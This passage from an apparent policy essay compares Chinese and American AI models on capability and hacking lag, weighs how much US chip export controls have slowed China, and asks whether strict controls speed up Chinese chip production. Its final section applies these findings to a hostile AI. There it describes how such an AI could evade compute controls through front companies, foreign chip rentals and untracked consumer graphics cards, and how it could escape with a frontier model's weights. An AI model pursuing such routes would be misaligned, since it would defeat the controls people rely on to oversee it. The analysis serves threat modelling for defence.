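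V4-Pro did worse on that network than an American model released seven months earlier, which hadn't been at the frontier either. Its lag on long attacks is therefore longer than the headline range. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from fewer tests, and warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities.

| Comparison of open with closed models | Lag |
|---|---|
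| General capability, January 2023 to October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 3 months |
| General capability, January to May 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Hacking, most of 2025 (AISI) | 6–10 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 (AISI) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Epoch AI) | 6–7 months |

The last figure, from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, uses a different score from AISI's, so comparing the two doesn't show whether the gap has widened since July. But there are signs that the hardest tasks remain out of reach. AISI and its American counterpart tested Moonshot's newer Kimi K3 on 41 real flaws in the software that runs code in Google's Chrome browser. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, K3 scored 32% and never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the most capable closed models did so on 20 of the 41. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* puts the leading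 American models' average score at about 76%.

All of these estimates may understate the lag. *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice as large on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't prepare for, as on public ones. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight months. Some of the difference may be because testers often run open models through outside companies, which can degrade the models' performance. American developers also keep some of their best models unreleased, so public comparisons don't include them.

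### Why the lag doesn't measure the controls

Measuring the effect of the controls would require knowing how far behind Chinese models would be without them. Nobody knows this, and neither study was designed to find out.

Enforcement was partial, and many of the chips reached China before the controls were tightened to cover them. DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. DeepSeek then built R1, the reasoning model that drew worldwide attention in January 2025, on V3. V3's success therefore shows what a Chinese company could do with chips that the first round of controls allowed.

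China's best-known models also needed comparatively little training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Epoch's speculative figure for xAI's Grok 4. V3.2 came out five months after Grok 4 and scored only one point lower. Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much compute as GPT-5, or 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Under the running example's assumptions, the Horinger data center could do that much computation in about two days. A shortage of chips can't have stopped Chinese companies from training models of this size, but it would limit their experiments, the number of customers they can serve, and any attempt at a much larger model.

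Export controls on chips don't stop developers from saving compute by copying published methods or by training on other models' outputs, which is called distillation. The Decoder's report gives distillation as a possible reason for Kimi K3's poor results on the hardest exploits. This is plausible because a model trained on other models' answers would get few worked examples of things those models refuse to do.

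The model of effective compute gives a rough idea of how much this help is worth. Epoch AI's import data imply that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022. In the running example, everyone else's effective compute grows 7.5-fold a year. A developer with a seventh of the leaders' compute and equally good algorithms would therefore trail by:

ln 7 / ln 7.5 ≈ 0.97 years, or about 12 months

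The measured lag is 4 to 7 months. For efficiency alone to explain the difference, Chinese developers would have to get two to three and a half times as much out of each operation as the leaders. Copying or skill could account for that. Rented chips could also explain some of the difference, because they don't appear in China's imports. But the seven-to-one ratio compares countries, and the ratio between individual developers could be quite different.

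### Whether the delay is still growing

One reading of this record is that the controls greatly reduced China's compute but barely delayed its models. By Epoch AI's measure, the models' average lag was three months before October 2025 and four months afterwards, a period in which China's share of compute fell. If followers can match frontier models from a few months earlier with a tenth of the compute, denying them more chips may not slow them much.

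Alternatively, the delay may have only begun. The models of early 2026 ran on chips bought over several years, including many that the controls now cover. The hardware gap is likely to widen, since Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to shrink relative to Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei has to rely on Chinese memory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that the shortage will worsen because demand for compute is rising fast.

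The data can't yet separate these readings, because the second predicts only a slow change. Suppose China's compute grows 1.5-fold a year (an invented rate) while everyone else's grows 2.5-fold. If algorithms improve equally for both, the lag lengthens by ln(2.5/1.5) / ln 7.5, or about three months a year. Epoch AI measured a smaller increase of one month. But the uncertainty range for the gap in points is 7 to 11, and the gap was about 7 points in October 2025, so the true change could be anywhere from zero to a clear widening.

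The first reading fits the evidence so far somewhat better, but the second relies on forecasts of hardware supply that seem sound. Results from 2027 and 2028, particularly those on private benchmarks, should be more informative because fewer Chinese models will then depend on chips from before the latest restrictions.

Chinese developers complain of a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's report on V3.2 attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training compute than its leading closed rivals. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said that serving customers used up most of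 his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote far more to research. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) describes Chinese technology leaders similarly lowering their expectations that month.

These statements deserve some weight, but a developer that wants permission to import Nvidia's chips has reason to stress the shortage. Huawei has reason to play it down, and one of its executives claimed in 2025 that Chinese chip companies had largely overcome the American restrictions, according to Geopolitechs.

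A model that lags by a few months can still do harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, which was six or seven months behind on hacking, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users received the update.

### Whether strict controls speed up Chinese production

Strict controls could create the competitor they were meant to hold back. When Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers there have to buy from Huawei and other local companies. Those sales fund the development of better chips and give Chinese makers of memory and chipmaking machines a guaranteed market.

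Ansari cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which controls that are too strict backfire because the rival country innovates faster, while controls that are too loose allow smuggling and other evasion to persist. In the model, controls work best between these extremes, with well-judged enforcement and costs that the exporting companies can bear. The point at which stricter controls on China would start to backfire is an empirical question that depends on how strongly Chinese investment responds to each restriction.

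Some evidence supports the argument. By the end of 2025 Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the largest source, at least by rated speed, of AI compute in China, and Epoch AI attributes this to the pause in Nvidia's exports. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. According to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, the delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

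Without export controls, Chinese developers would still mostly buy from Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Lifting the controls would therefore take customers away from Huawei, as assumed in the argument.

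But Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, five years before the Netherlands blocked export of the EUV machine. In 2026 it held back imports of H200 chips that Washington had approved. Since Beijing refused foreign chips it could get, it would have supported Huawei even without the controls. Only part of the growth in Chinese production is therefore a response to them.

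Having guaranteed customers also doesn't get a chipmaker the parts it lacks. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly 3-fold to 9-fold. Multiplying the two gives an overall advantage of about 200 to 1 in 2026 and 100 to 1 in 2028. China is catching up in memory, but its stalled chip technology offsets most of that gain.

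A simple calculation shows when faster growth in Chinese production would outweigh the imports lost to a ban. Suppose China makes 880,000 H100-equivalents in the first year of the ban, and output then grows 40% a year instead of the 20% it would have grown without the ban (both rates are invented). Suppose also that the ban keeps out 3 million H200s a year, an export figure the Council on Foreign Relations discusses.

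| Imports denied each year | Year in which the extra production makes up for all lost imports |
|---|---|
| 1 million H100-equivalents | Seventh |
| 3 million H100-equivalents | Tenth |

The objection that the targeted state will become self-sufficient is therefore weak if the defender needs to hold it back for only two or three years. The objection becomes serious over a decade, especially if the controls cover finished chips but not the machines and memory needed to make substitutes.

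### What carries over to a hostile AI

Chinese companies got around the controls by using intermediaries, renting chips abroad and buying products that fell just below a threshold. An AI could use most of these methods too, since none of them requires being a state. Four years passed between the first American rules on AI chips and the rule that explicitly covered rentals, and an AI with money and a few front companies could do a lot in that time.

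Restrictions aimed at a hostile AI would be politically easier in one respect, because hardly anyone would openly defend sales to it, whereas Nvidia and the Dutch government lobbied against restrictions on China because legal trade was at stake. But the buyer would be harder to identify. An exporter can usually tell that a buyer has its headquarters in China, while an AI could hide behind an ordinary American or European company.

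China's hardware growth is a poor guide to how fast an AI could expand its computing power. China has territory, power stations, its own fabs and a government willing to spend heavily on them. Huawei supplies hundreds of thousands of the H100-equivalents China adds each year. An AI without a state behind it would have no such production, so an equally strict cutoff would reduce its growth much more.

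Of the findings on China, the capability lag applies least to other adversaries. It measures how long Chinese developers take to reach a level that someone else has already reached. An AI that escaped with the weights of a leading model would start at that level, and no restriction on chips could push it back. A reckless American developer would also start there, with large clusters and a legal right to buy more chips.

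China's record probably overstates how quickly a cut-off adversary could advance beyond that level, because Chinese developers can copy the leaders, while an AI already at the frontier would have no one to copy until its opponents moved ahead.

An AI adversary might also need less hardware to stay dangerous than China needs to compete. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. An AI that lost its large clusters could therefore use cards that export controls don't track to run a model about as capable as the previous year's best.
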